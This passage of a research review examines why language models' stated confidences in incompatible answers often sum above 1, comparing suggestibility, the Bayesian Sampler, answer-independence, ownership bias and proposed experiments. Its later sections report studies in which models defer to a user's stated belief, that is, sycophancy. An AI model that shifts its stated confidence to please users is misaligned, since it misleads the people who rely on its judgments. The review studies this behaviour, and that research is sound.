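
Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, had an average total of 1.14, and its total exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen3.8-27B had an average total of 0.71 when Li and colleagues read its confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", much as P(True) does. When they had the model write its probabilities instead, its average confidence in a single label implies a total of about 1.03, with 0.91 on the sentence pairs and 1.22 on the biomedical questions. Whether a total exceeds 1 therefore depends on the model, the task and the method of reading confidence.

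If a model always gained confidence in whatever claim it saw, its total shouldn't be 0.71 unless a stronger bias pulled the other way. Qwen3.8-27B did lean heavily toward "no" in this format. In 196 of 480 cases, it rejected both the statement that a label applied and the statement that it didn't. Jev's behavior fits the hypothesis better. The combined probability it gave a statement and its negation tended to be too high, by an average of 0.13 where it was least sure of the statement and only 0.01 where it was most sure. But the prompts contained the text that the models had to judge, so uncertainty here came mostly from borderline cases and less from missing facts.

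Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven frontier models on another rule, the law of total probability. It requires a direct estimate to agree with one built up from separate cases:

P(*X*) = Σ P(*z*) × P(*X* given *z*)

In one item, three invented news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt describes their track records. One source, the Gazette, is either careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with a probability of 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate prompt and checked whether a model's direct answer for the overall probability agreed with the value calculated from its other answers.

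He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the error in the direct answer (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Correlation with error |
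|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.40 |

The gap was about 4.5 times as large in the least coherent model as in the most coherent one. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. This is partly inevitable, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap can still be used to flag an unreliable answer when nobody knows the right one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's comparison of right and wrong answers relies on the same kind of link between incoherence and error.

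The gaps are weak evidence about suggestibility because they had no common direction. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its parts implied, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. Potash also ran a more relevant side check, asking separately about each of the incompatible cases, such as a careful and a careless Gazette, and adding up the answers. The median distance of these totals from 1 was at most 0.02 for every model.

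This result differs greatly from the total of 5.91 for the contents of a cello case, but the conditions were different too. The prompts contained all the relevant evidence, and the models wrote out hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answered. Suggestibility should be weak when a model has the information it needs, so the result is compatible with the hypothesis but does not test its main prediction. A median also does not reflect rare extreme totals, which contributed to the difference in the trivia study.

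### Separate and joint questions

Forecasts give a model less to work with. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B about events in politics, business and technology that hadn't happened yet. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules:

- The probabilities of an event and of its opposite must sum to 1.
- A stricter version of an event can't be more probable than a looser one. Russia can't be more likely to control at least 75% of the Donbas than at least 70%.
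- Two wordings of the same event must get the same probability.

A forecaster who breaks any of these rules is exposed to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Filbry and colleagues first asked each question in a separate conversation, and for almost every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions followed one another in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

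Only the first rule bears on suggestibility, because a suggestible model should give an event and its opposite probabilities that sum to more than 100%. Gemini did this in one example, giving 35% to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by September 2026 and 88% to there being none. But Gemma gave the same two outcomes 15% and 80%, which sum to less than 100%. Filbry and colleagues counted any departure from a rule as a violation, however small, and didn't record its size or direction. The models' answers vary somewhat from one request to the next, so chance alone would produce many violations.

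The study does show why measuring total confidence requires separate prompts. The models' answers became far more coherent when their earlier answers were in context, although those answers added no information about the events. This coherence doesn't guarantee better calibration. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared written percentages for an answer shown on its own with those from a single reply listing ten guesses and their probabilities. On trivia questions, the joint list had a lower ECE for Llama-3.2-3B (0.146 against 0.226) and Gemma-3-4B (0.254 against 0.311), but a higher one for Qwen3-8B (0.341 against 0.310) and Qwen3-1.7B (0.538 against 0.364).

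## Could something other than suggestibility produce these totals?

A total above 1 shows that a model's confidences in incompatible answers are incoherent, but not that presenting the answers raised those confidences, because the model's confidence was not measured without the claim in view. At least two other processes would produce totals above 1. A model may pull all its probability judgments toward the middle of the scale, or it may state roughly the same high number whatever answer it is judging.

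### Three formulas for the total

The total changes differently under each of these accounts as *k*, the number of incompatible answers on the list, changes. The comparison is simplest when the list is complete, so that exactly one answer is true and the model's underlying confidences sum to 1.

In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's multiplicative model, the total equals the shared multiplier *β*, however long the list is. If *β* is 1.5, the total is 1.5 whether the list has two answers or ten.

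The pull toward the middle comes from the Bayesian Sampler, a psychological model of how people judge probabilities, which Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, apply to language models. It supposes that a person imagines *N* cases (mental samples) and counts those in which the event happens. The person also starts with a prior, an expectation that the probability is somewhere around one half. A prior of strength *b* has the same effect as *b* extra samples in which the event happened and *b* in which it didn't. If the event's underlying probability is *p*, the average judgment is

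(*N* × *p* + *b*) / (*N* + 2*b*)

With ten samples and a prior of strength 1, an impossible event gets 1/12, or 8%, and a certain one gets 11/12, or 92%. Adding up the judgments for *k* incompatible answers gives

total = (*N* + *k* × *b*) / (*N* + 2*b*)

which is 12/12 = 1 for two answers and 20/12 = 1.67 for ten. With two answers, the upward pull on one cancels the downward pull on the other. With ten, most of the answers have underlying probabilities far below one half, so the prior mostly pushes them up.

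If the model gives every answer the same score *c*, the total for *k* answers is *k* × *c*. A constant score of 0.9 gives a total of 1.8 for two answers and 9 for ten. A constant score is the extreme form of answer-independence, the tendency of stated confidence to change little when the answer changes.

| Account | Total for *k* answers | Example | Two answers | Ten answers | Highest possible total for ten |
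|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared multiplier | *β* | *β* = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Bayesian Sampler | (*N* + *kb*) / (*N* + 2*b*) | *N* = 10, *b* = 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Constant score | *kc* | *c* = 0.9 | 1.8 | 9 | 10 |

The sampler can also explain why totals are higher where a model knows less, if less knowledge means fewer samples. With *b* = 1 and ten answers, the total rises from 1.67 for ten samples to 3.67 for one sample and 5 for none. This calculation does not depend on which claim the question presents. Wang and Stengel-Eskin say their totals are consistent with Zhu and Griffiths's account, in which the same prior enters every judgment.

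### Evidence for the sampler

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics and society. The models gave separate probabilities for each event, for both together, for either, and for one without the other. Zhu and Griffiths then combined these numbers into sums that should equal zero, such as

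P(*A*) + P(*B* and not *A*) − P(*A* or *B*) = 0

Under the sampler, the prior adds *b* / (*N* + 2*b*) to each term. With two positive terms and one negative, one of these amounts remains after the other two cancel, which is 0.083 with the values used above. Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms should average zero, and sums with two more positive terms than negative ones should average twice that amount. The models' answers followed this pattern, as people's do. The deviations were smaller in the larger models.

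But Zhu and Griffiths point out that a rival theory fits the result equally well. In that theory, the judge has no prior but misreads some of the samples. If the chance of misreading a sample is *d*, the average judgment is (1 − 2*d*) × *p* + *d*, which is the sampler's formula with *d* in place of *b* / (*N* + 2*b*). So random misreading could also push a total for ten answers above 1.

They also note that someone who answered 0.5 to everything would produce similar deviations. They set this aside because both people and language models vary their answers when asked the same question again. That variation rules out a constant answer, but not answers that vary a little around a common default.

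### Ten answers about a mufti

The sampler has a limit that some of the published examples exceed. On average, it rates an answer above 50% only if the answer's underlying probability is above 50%, which can be true of at most one of several incompatible answers. The total is highest, at *k*/2, when the model draws no samples and gives every answer exactly 50%.

The limit for ten answers is 5. Both totals for GPT-4.1's answers about the Mufti of Tunisia exceeded it, at 9.56 for the written percentages and 6.19 for the P(True) scores. For Qwen3-8B's answers about the cello case, the weights reduce the ten answers to the equivalent of about eight, so the limit is about 4, but the total was 5.91.

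Low totals are also hard to explain with the sampler. With ten samples and a prior of strength 1, ten answers should total at least 0.83 even if the model judges all of them false, because the prior alone gives each answer about 8%. But many of the questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly had totals near 0. The sampler could produce totals that low only with a very large number of samples, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of knowledge. The sampler may still account for moderate totals, since Wang and Stengel-Eskin selected the mufti and cello cases as illustrations, and these may not be typical.

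A different prior would remove the upper limit. If the prior has an average of *m* instead of one half and counts as *s* samples, the total becomes (*N* + *k* × *s* × *m*) / (*N* + *s*). With *m* = 0.95 and no samples, ten answers total 9.5. But the model is then giving every answer the same score of 95%, so with this change the sampling explanation becomes the same as answer-independence wherever the model has no information.

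A constant score of about 0.96 fits the written percentages for the mufti well. It doesn't fit the P(True) scores for the same question, which ranged from 0.12 for "22 years" to 0.90 for "Three years" and "11 years". It also doesn't fit the cello case, where Qwen3-8B almost ruled out a pair of binoculars, or the claims about Kalki Koechlin, where it gave 0.00 to the claim that she played Nandini in *Titanic*. How constant the scores look depends on how the model is asked and which answers are listed.

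The shared multiplier can match any total, but it is harder to interpret because stated confidence can't exceed 100%. If GPT-4.1's underlying confidence was 30% for one of the ten answers and 7.8% for each of the others, a multiplier of 12 would give the favorite 360%, capped at 100%, and each of the others 93%. The total would then be 9.4 instead of 12. Dividing each answer's stated confidence by that total gives 10.6% for the favorite and 9.9% for each of the others, which removes almost all of the model's preference.

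Multiplying the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), instead of the probability would avoid the ceiling. A factor of 12 would then turn 30% into 84% and 7.8% into 50%. But the total would no longer equal the multiplier. In this example, it would be 5.4 instead of 12. Bayes' rule also multiplies the odds. In the example with 40 possible birth years, a question from the partly informed person multiplies the odds of the year it names by 39.

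### Scores that hardly depend on the answer

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue that answer-independence is a primary cause of overconfidence. They tested Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, general knowledge and logic questions. They sampled up to 30 answers from the model for each trivia question and used the multiple-choice options for the other two sets. They showed the model the question with one answer at a time and recorded the probability it gave to every possible confidence rating, such as the digits 0 to 9. They then compared these distributions for each pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap.

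Most of the divergences were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones. The pattern was the same when one answer in each pair was right and the other wrong. Seo and colleagues count two distributions as similar if the divergence is 0.1 or less, which is a lenient standard. Suppose a model rates one answer 9 with probability 90% and 0 with probability 10%, and another answer 9 with probability 60% and 0 with probability 40%. Its average confidence is 90% for the first answer and 60% for the second, but the divergence is only 0.06. The concentration near zero is therefore stronger evidence than the share below the cutoff.

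In one test, Seo and colleagues came close to measuring confidence without a claim present by replacing the answer with an equal number of padding tokens, which are meaningless filler. Llama-3.1-8B on trivia and Mistral-7B on logic questions still gave mostly high ratings. If a model reports high confidence when the answer is blank, its high confidence in "1980" may have nothing to do with seeing that year. But padding is an unnatural substitute for an answer. The prompt's format also still implied that the model had answered, and that alone may be enough to produce a high rating.

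Seo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to make their ratings depend more on the answer. Each training example paired a right answer with a wrong one that the model had also produced. The training pushed the two distributions of ratings apart, the right answer's average rating above the wrong one's, and the sum of the two averages toward 1. Gemma's ECE on trivia fell from 0.219 to 0.062, and its AUC rose from 0.527 to 0.774. Ratings of padding also dropped sharply in the models they checked.

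The improvement doesn't establish that answer-independence caused the overconfidence, because half the training answers were wrong and the models may have learned to give lower ratings in general. Gemma's results on science questions that the models got right more than 90% of the time suggest that this happened. The training raised its ECE on these questions from 0.049 to 0.142, and the error was all underconfidence. But a version of the training that only pushed the distributions apart, without specifying which answer should get the higher ratings, lowered Gemma's trivia ECE to 0.086. Training on the right answers alone, without any of these pushes, left it at 0.230.

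Small models often give nearly constant scores across questions too. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, had seven chat models answer 524 trivia questions and state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. On average, the models stated 95% or more on 91.7% of the questions, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Two models never stated a confidence below 50%. The models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly, and the AUC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

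Even so, the scores were somewhat informative. Questions that more of the models got wrong tended to receive lower average confidence, with a correlation of 0.50. Cacioli used a single minimal prompt and always took the model's most probable output, so a richer prompt might produce more varied scores. The models also rated only their own answers, so the experiment shows saturation but not how they would have rated a competing answer.

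Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, varied the answer by inserting one of their choice where the model would normally write its own, and had the model complete only the probability. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The models' stated confidence was only 5.6 points higher for the right answer than for a plausible wrong one, taken from another model's mistakes on the same question. In 46% of pairs the two answers got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more.

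The wording of a right answer mattered more than correctness. On trivia questions, the standard form of the right answer got 11.4 points more confidence than an accepted alternative name for the same thing. A model whose confidence didn't depend at all on the answer would show no such difference.

When Kim and Kang supplied an answer to a different question, average confidence dropped to 18.3%. They did this only on questions that none of the other models had answered wrongly, so part of the drop may reflect how easy those questions were. The result still shows that these models can reject an answer, and that their scores are nearly constant only among plausible ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which substituted answers while tracing the computation inside the network, also reports evidence of a weak link between confidence and correctness.

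### Why wrong answers would have higher totals

A constant score can't by itself explain why Wang and Stengel-Eskin found higher totals on questions that the model got wrong. If Qwen3-8B gave 0.9 to every answer to every question, the scores for ten distinct answers would total 9 whether or not its main answer was right.

The score might instead differ between questions but be the same for every answer to a given question. That would make the mismatch worse. Qwen3-8B's P(True) for its main answer had an AUC of 0.817 on trivia, so right answers usually got higher confidence than wrong ones. If the alternatives had the same score as the main answer, the totals would have been higher on the questions the model got right, but the study found they were higher on the questions it got wrong. The model must therefore have given the alternatives higher scores when its main answer was wrong.

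But the way distractors are chosen and weighted could make the totals differ even if the model gave every answer the same score, because the number of distinct answers varies between questions. On an easy question, the ten most probable answers may include several rewordings of the main answer, which get a contradiction weight near 0. If there are four rewordings and five real competitors, a model that gives every answer 0.9 has a total of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. On a hard question, the list may contain the main answer and nine real competitors, for a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

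The plausibility of the distractors could have a larger effect. When a model knows the answer, it puts most of its probability there, and the other answers on the list may be poor. When it doesn't know, all ten answers may be plausible. Suppose a model checks only whether an answer is of a suitable kind, and gives 80% to any plausible answer and 18% to any other. Its stated confidences would total 2.4 for a list with one plausible answer and nine poor ones, and 8 for a list of ten plausible answers.

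This imaginary model treats "could this be right?" as if it were "how likely is this to be right?". It produces the higher totals on wrong answers, it is badly overconfident, and its scores for poor candidates resemble the ones Kim and Kang measured. Yet it isn't suggestible, because seeing a claim doesn't change its standard for what counts as plausible. The preliminary study can't distinguish such a model from one whose confidence rises when a claim appears.

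Researchers could find out how much of the difference comes from the distractors by keeping the lists comparable. For each question, they could write ten distinct answers of the same kind, such as ten birth years, and use the same list for a model that knows the answer and one that doesn't. Any remaining difference in the totals would come from the models' scores, not the makeup of the list. Researchers still wouldn't know whether the less informed model was suggestible or merely unable to rule anything out.

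### Experiments that could separate the accounts

One way to test the sampler is to pair a claim with its negation. With a pair, *k* is 2, so the sampler predicts an average total of exactly 1, whatever the strength of the prior or the number of samples. The shared multiplier predicts a total above 1, and a constant score of 0.9 predicts 1.8. People's totals are close to 1, as the sampler predicts. Support theory, a psychological account of probability judgment, also holds that people's probabilities for two complementary hypotheses add up to about 100%, and that their probabilities for three or more add up to over 100%.

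Li and colleagues ran this test on 480 pairs, using the questions about sentence pairs and biomedical studies. Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 1.054 on average. It gave more than 50% to both in 47 pairs and less than 50% to both in 10. Jev's average total was also 1.054. When Li and colleagues instead read Qwen's confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the average total was 0.736. The margins of error exclude 1 in all three cases, but none of the averages is close to 1.8.

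Jev's three labels had an average total of 1.14, so a single label got 0.380 on average, where coherence requires 0.333. The total for the pairs implies that the negations averaged 0.674, where coherence requires 0.667. They would have averaged 0.76 under a shared multiplier of 1.14, 0.62 under the sampler fitted to the same total, and 0.380 under a constant score. Jev's excess is almost entirely in the statements that a label applies, which none of the simple formulas predicts.

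Repeating the test on obscure birth years that a model doesn't know would be more informative, but it would have two problems. If ten years are equally likely, the model should already assign 90% confidence to "not born in 1980", which leaves little room for an increase. The negated claim also mentions 1980, so a habit of copying might make that year seem more likely and lower confidence in the negation. A better pair would be "born before 1985" and "born in 1985 or later", for an actor about whom the model has no information. Both claims are positive, and confidence in each starts near 50%.

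The two questions would have to go in separate prompts, because a model given both together can make its answers sum to 1. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes a test in which a Gemma model estimated the probabilities of dice rolls. When one prompt contained both an event and its complement, and the model could reason before answering, its two probabilities almost always summed to 1.

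Dividing a claim into smaller ones would help distinguish the multiplier explanation from the constant-score explanation. A model could state its confidence that Kang was born in the 1980s and then, in ten separate prompts, its confidence in each year of that decade. The ten figures should add up to the figure for the decade if all the claims share a multiplier and none reaches the ceiling, or to ten times that figure if every claim gets the same score. Under the sampler explanation, the total should fall between these two values, because each of the ten claims gets its own share of the prior.

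Asking how likely it is that 1980 is wrong would show whether a model simply favors high numbers. A model that tends to write "90%" should write it again, while one that has become more confident in 1980 should write a low number. This question hints that the answer may be wrong, so the hint would have to be equally strong in every condition.

Self-consistency estimates confidence from the share of repeated samples that agree, so no prompt contains a candidate answer. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests, Qwen3-8B's ECE on trivia was 0.236 with self-consistency and 0.240 with P(True), so its calibration was about equally poor whether or not the prompt contained an answer. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, ECE was 0.220 with self-consistency and 0.547 with P(True). Suggestibility would produce such a gap, but judging an answer and producing one are different tasks, and a model that only checked whether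 an answer was plausible would show the same gap.

To isolate the effect of presentation, an experiment has to change the claim presented while keeping the question the same. For example, every prompt could state that a program drew a year at random, then ask whether Kang was born in 1980. The year drawn would be 1980 in half the prompts and 1990 in the other half. The sampler, a constant score and a plausibility check would all give the same confidence in both halves, and so would sensible inference from a random draw. Higher confidence after 1980 would be suggestibility of the copying kind. The experiment would measure only the effect of a second mention, because the question already mentions 1980.

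## Does it matter who appears to have stated the claim?

In a chat, a candidate answer such as "1980" can appear in the user's turn or in an earlier assistant turn, as if the model had written it. If a mention alone raises confidence, it shouldn't matter whose turn the answer is in. If the effect comes mainly from a tendency to please people, confidence should be higher when the answer is in the user's turn.

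Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two positions and found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears in the assistant's turn. They call this ownership bias.

### One answer, two positions

Their main experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects and four options per question. For every question, the researchers presented each option as the answer twice, once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's. They asked for confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

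These are the average gains in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer was in the assistant's turn instead of the user's:

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
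| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

Every difference is positive, but the size varies a lot, and larger models aren't consistently less biased. Confidence rose for wrong options as well as right ones. In one cluster of wrong options, confidence was close to 0% when the claim appeared in the user's turn and as high as 60% when it appeared in the assistant's.

Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's four confidences should add up to 100%. With P(True), the average total was about 135% when the claim appeared in the user's turn and 198% when it appeared in the assistant's. With written percentages, the totals were about 243% and 315%. These pairings are inferred from the average differences in the table, 15.8 points per option for P(True) and 18.1 for written percentages, which multiplied by four give the gaps of about 63 and 72 points between the totals.

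Totals are therefore too high whoever appears to have given the answer, and they are higher when the model appears to have given it. Moving the answer to the user's turn removes about two thirds of the excess over 100% when confidence is measured with P(True), but only a third when the model writes a percentage.

The excess that remains when the claim is in the user's turn is compatible with suggestibility, but a model that gave every option about 61% would also reach a total of 243%. The Bayesian Sampler would not, since its limit for four answers is 200%. Every MMLU prompt also listed all four options, so the model always saw every claim, and only the option put forward as the answer changed between prompts.

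The bias also appeared on other questions and in a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The first three rows are averages over the same six open models:

| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU without listed options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| MMLU with listed options, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

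Removing the list of options from MMLU halved the effect on P(True) but made little difference to the written percentages. The average gain in P(True) on mathematics includes widely different results, such as 36.6 points for the larger Llama model and only 2.2 for the larger Gemma model.

### Were the answers really the model's own?

In the main experiment, the researchers inserted each of the four options into the assistant's turn, and the model would have chosen at most one of them. At least three quarters of the "own" answers were therefore answers the model would not have given.

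The apparent source of an answer matters under the explanation that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose, in which a model implicitly trusts its own process of generation and so infers that it must have been confident in any answer it gave. That inference has some merit when the model did choose the answer, because the choice carries information about the model's knowledge. It is a mistake when the answer was inserted, but the model can't easily detect the mistake. A similar problem occurs when a model treats a question about 1980 as a hint from an informed person, although a program picked the year.

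The prompts also differ in more than the position of the answer. For percentages and phrases, the assistant version first tells the model to answer the question, then later asks how confident it is in "your answer". The user version introduces a multiple-choice question "(with answer)" and asks about "the answer". The assistant version also takes three messages instead of one. The paper describes the position of the answer as the only difference, but the word "your" could account for some of the effect.

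Testing every combination of position and wording would settle this. Adding a neutral turn with no answer in it would also help. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of control to study how biased users affect models. It compares prompts with no user turn, a neutral one and a biased one, because adding any turn, whatever it contains, makes the input a dialogue.

### Answers that the model did give

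An earlier experiment avoids the problem of inserted answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. The procedure had three steps:

1. The model chose a latitude, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to that choice.
2. A second prompt repeated the question. In the assistant's turn it showed either the model's real answer or "xx" in its place.
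3. The prompt described advice from a second language model, which didn't exist. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank, and came with a stated accuracy. The model then gave its final answer.

Researchers can hide a model's first answer from it by replacing the answer with "xx" in the prompt, which they can't do with a person. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the model's final confidence in its first choice almost exactly matched what Bayes' rule required. When the answer was shown, the model's confidence was 21 points too high, although this gave the model no new information. Across all the kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first choice was shown and in 32.5% when it was hidden.

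Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of the two option letters, which isn't verbalized confidence as this report defines it. Still, their result shows that answers a model actually gave can produce an effect like the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found mostly with inserted answers.

The model is unlikely to have simply repeated whatever answer was shown as its own. In a follow-up, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for its real answer. This question was easy to check, however, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

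In another follow-up, the researchers told the model that the displayed answer came from a different language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and the model departed from that answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This result fits poorly with the idea that any further mention of an answer makes a model favor it. But both latitudes were already in the question, so the experiment can't measure the effect of a first mention. The researchers also report only how often the model changed its answer, and confidence can shift without changing the answer.

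### Base models, and a cheap remedy

Ownership bias requires a model that has learned to take the assistant's part. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore also tested the base versions of their six models, and the instruction-tuned versions without the chat template (the markup that divides a conversation into turns). These are the average ECEs on MMLU, calculated over all four options:

| Version and position of the answer | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
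|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no turns | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruction-tuned, no turns | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Instruction-tuned, assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Instruction-tuned, user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Most of the loss in calibration appears with instruction tuning, before any chat turns are used. Using the chat format, with the answer in the assistant's turn, then makes calibration slightly worse on average.

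The base models' ECE also limits their average total confidence across the four options. A quarter of the options are right, and average confidence can't differ from that share by more than the ECE. With P(True), the base models' average total was therefore at most 4 × (0.25 + 0.096) = 1.38, or 138%. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, whose ECE was 0.027, the average total must have been between 89% and 111%.

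That model had a Brier score of 0.099, better than the 0.1875 it would have had by giving 25% to everything. (The base version of the smaller Gemma model had an even lower ECE, 0.021, but its Brier score was 0.188, so its confidence scores were about as useful as a constant 25%.) So at least one large base model could consider each option as the answer without giving the options far too much confidence in total. Its totals may still have been high on hard questions and low on easy ones. But if learning to predict text were enough to make P(True) rise for every claim presented, the average should have been higher.

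To counter this bias, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose having a program copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask for a confidence rating there. This requires no retraining, and on MMLU it lowered the average ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. The phrases became better calibrated than those of the base models.

Even with the answer in the user's turn, the average Brier score was 0.208 for P(True) and 0.352 for percentages, both worse than always answering 25%. Only the phrases did slightly better than that, at 0.181.

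Testing all four options also favors any method that lowers confidence, because three of the four are wrong. In normal use, a program asks only about the answer that the model chose, and Qwen3 30B chose correctly on about 83% of the questions. Taking 35 points off its stated percentage could leave the model underconfident. The results without listed options are more reassuring, because those prompts contained a single answer and the remedy still reduced average ECE by 0.063 to 0.181, depending on the questions and the method. An AUC would show whether the remedy also makes right answers easier to tell from wrong ones, but the evaluation used only ECE, the Brier score and average confidence.

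### Is it sycophancy?

Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that suggestibility might be related to sycophancy, or agreeing in order to please the user. Instruction tuning trains models to satisfy users, so a model might accept a user's claim because it can't refute it. This is an argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false. A model that knows nothing about Kang Ji-hwan can't refute either 1980 or 1990, so it would accept both.

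Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reply that if sycophancy were the main influence on stated confidence, models would give more confidence to answers in the user's turn than to answers in their own, but they give less. This is a good objection to the wish to please as the main cause. It is a weaker objection to ignorance as an explanation, since a model that can't refute an unfamiliar answer in the user's turn can't refute it in its own turn either.

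The test of sycophancy is also mild, because the user in these prompts supplies an answer but never claims to believe it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used similar prompts. Their trivia prompt mentions "a candidate answer" without naming a speaker, and one of their biography prompts attributes the claim to a passage about the person, so neither gives the model a user's opinion to agree with.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured how stating an opinion in the prompt changed the probabilities that models wrote. The models estimated how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether it was acceptable in a given culture. The baseline prompt asked about an outcome without mentioning anyone's opinion. A second version said that a named person believed in the outcome, and a third replaced that person with "I". The table gives the average changes in log-odds, where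 an increase of 0.4 raises a probability of 50% to about 60%.

| Model | Adding a third party's belief | Replacing the third party with "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The comparison includes a third party because another person's opinion can be real evidence. The second column shows the extra influence of the belief being the user's rather than a third party's, which was positive and statistically significant in all six models. GPT-4o mini responded mostly to the fact that somebody held the belief, while the small Llama models responded only when the user held it.

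Models become more confident in a claim when the user states a belief in it. This doesn't contradict ownership bias, because Atwell and colleagues compared a user's belief with a stranger's or with none, but not with the model's own answer. Every version of their prompt also named the outcome, so the baseline would already include any effect of merely presenting it.

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested newer models in ordinary conversation. They wrote 32 prompts, some skeptical and some credulous, for each of 349 claims, and removed prompts that supplied new evidence. Two other language models rated how much support each prompt and reply expressed for the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds against the prompt's. A score of 0 means the user's attitude has no effect on the reply.

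| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

For a claim that a model would otherwise consider 50% likely, a score of 28 means that its expressed support rises from about 40% to 60% as the user goes from sounding 20% sure to 80% sure. With a score of 70, it rises from 27% to 73%. The second column of scores comes from prompts that assign a task, such as writing a notice, and assume the claim is true. All 18 models in the study deferred more on these prompts, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim mattered.

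A low score doesn't rule out suggestibility. The calculation fits a separate baseline for each claim, and every prompt about a claim mentions it. If mentioning the claim raised support by the same amount (in log-odds) in every reply, the baseline would absorb the increase and the slope would stay the same. Claude Fable 5 could therefore be suggestible even if it isn't sycophantic in conversation.

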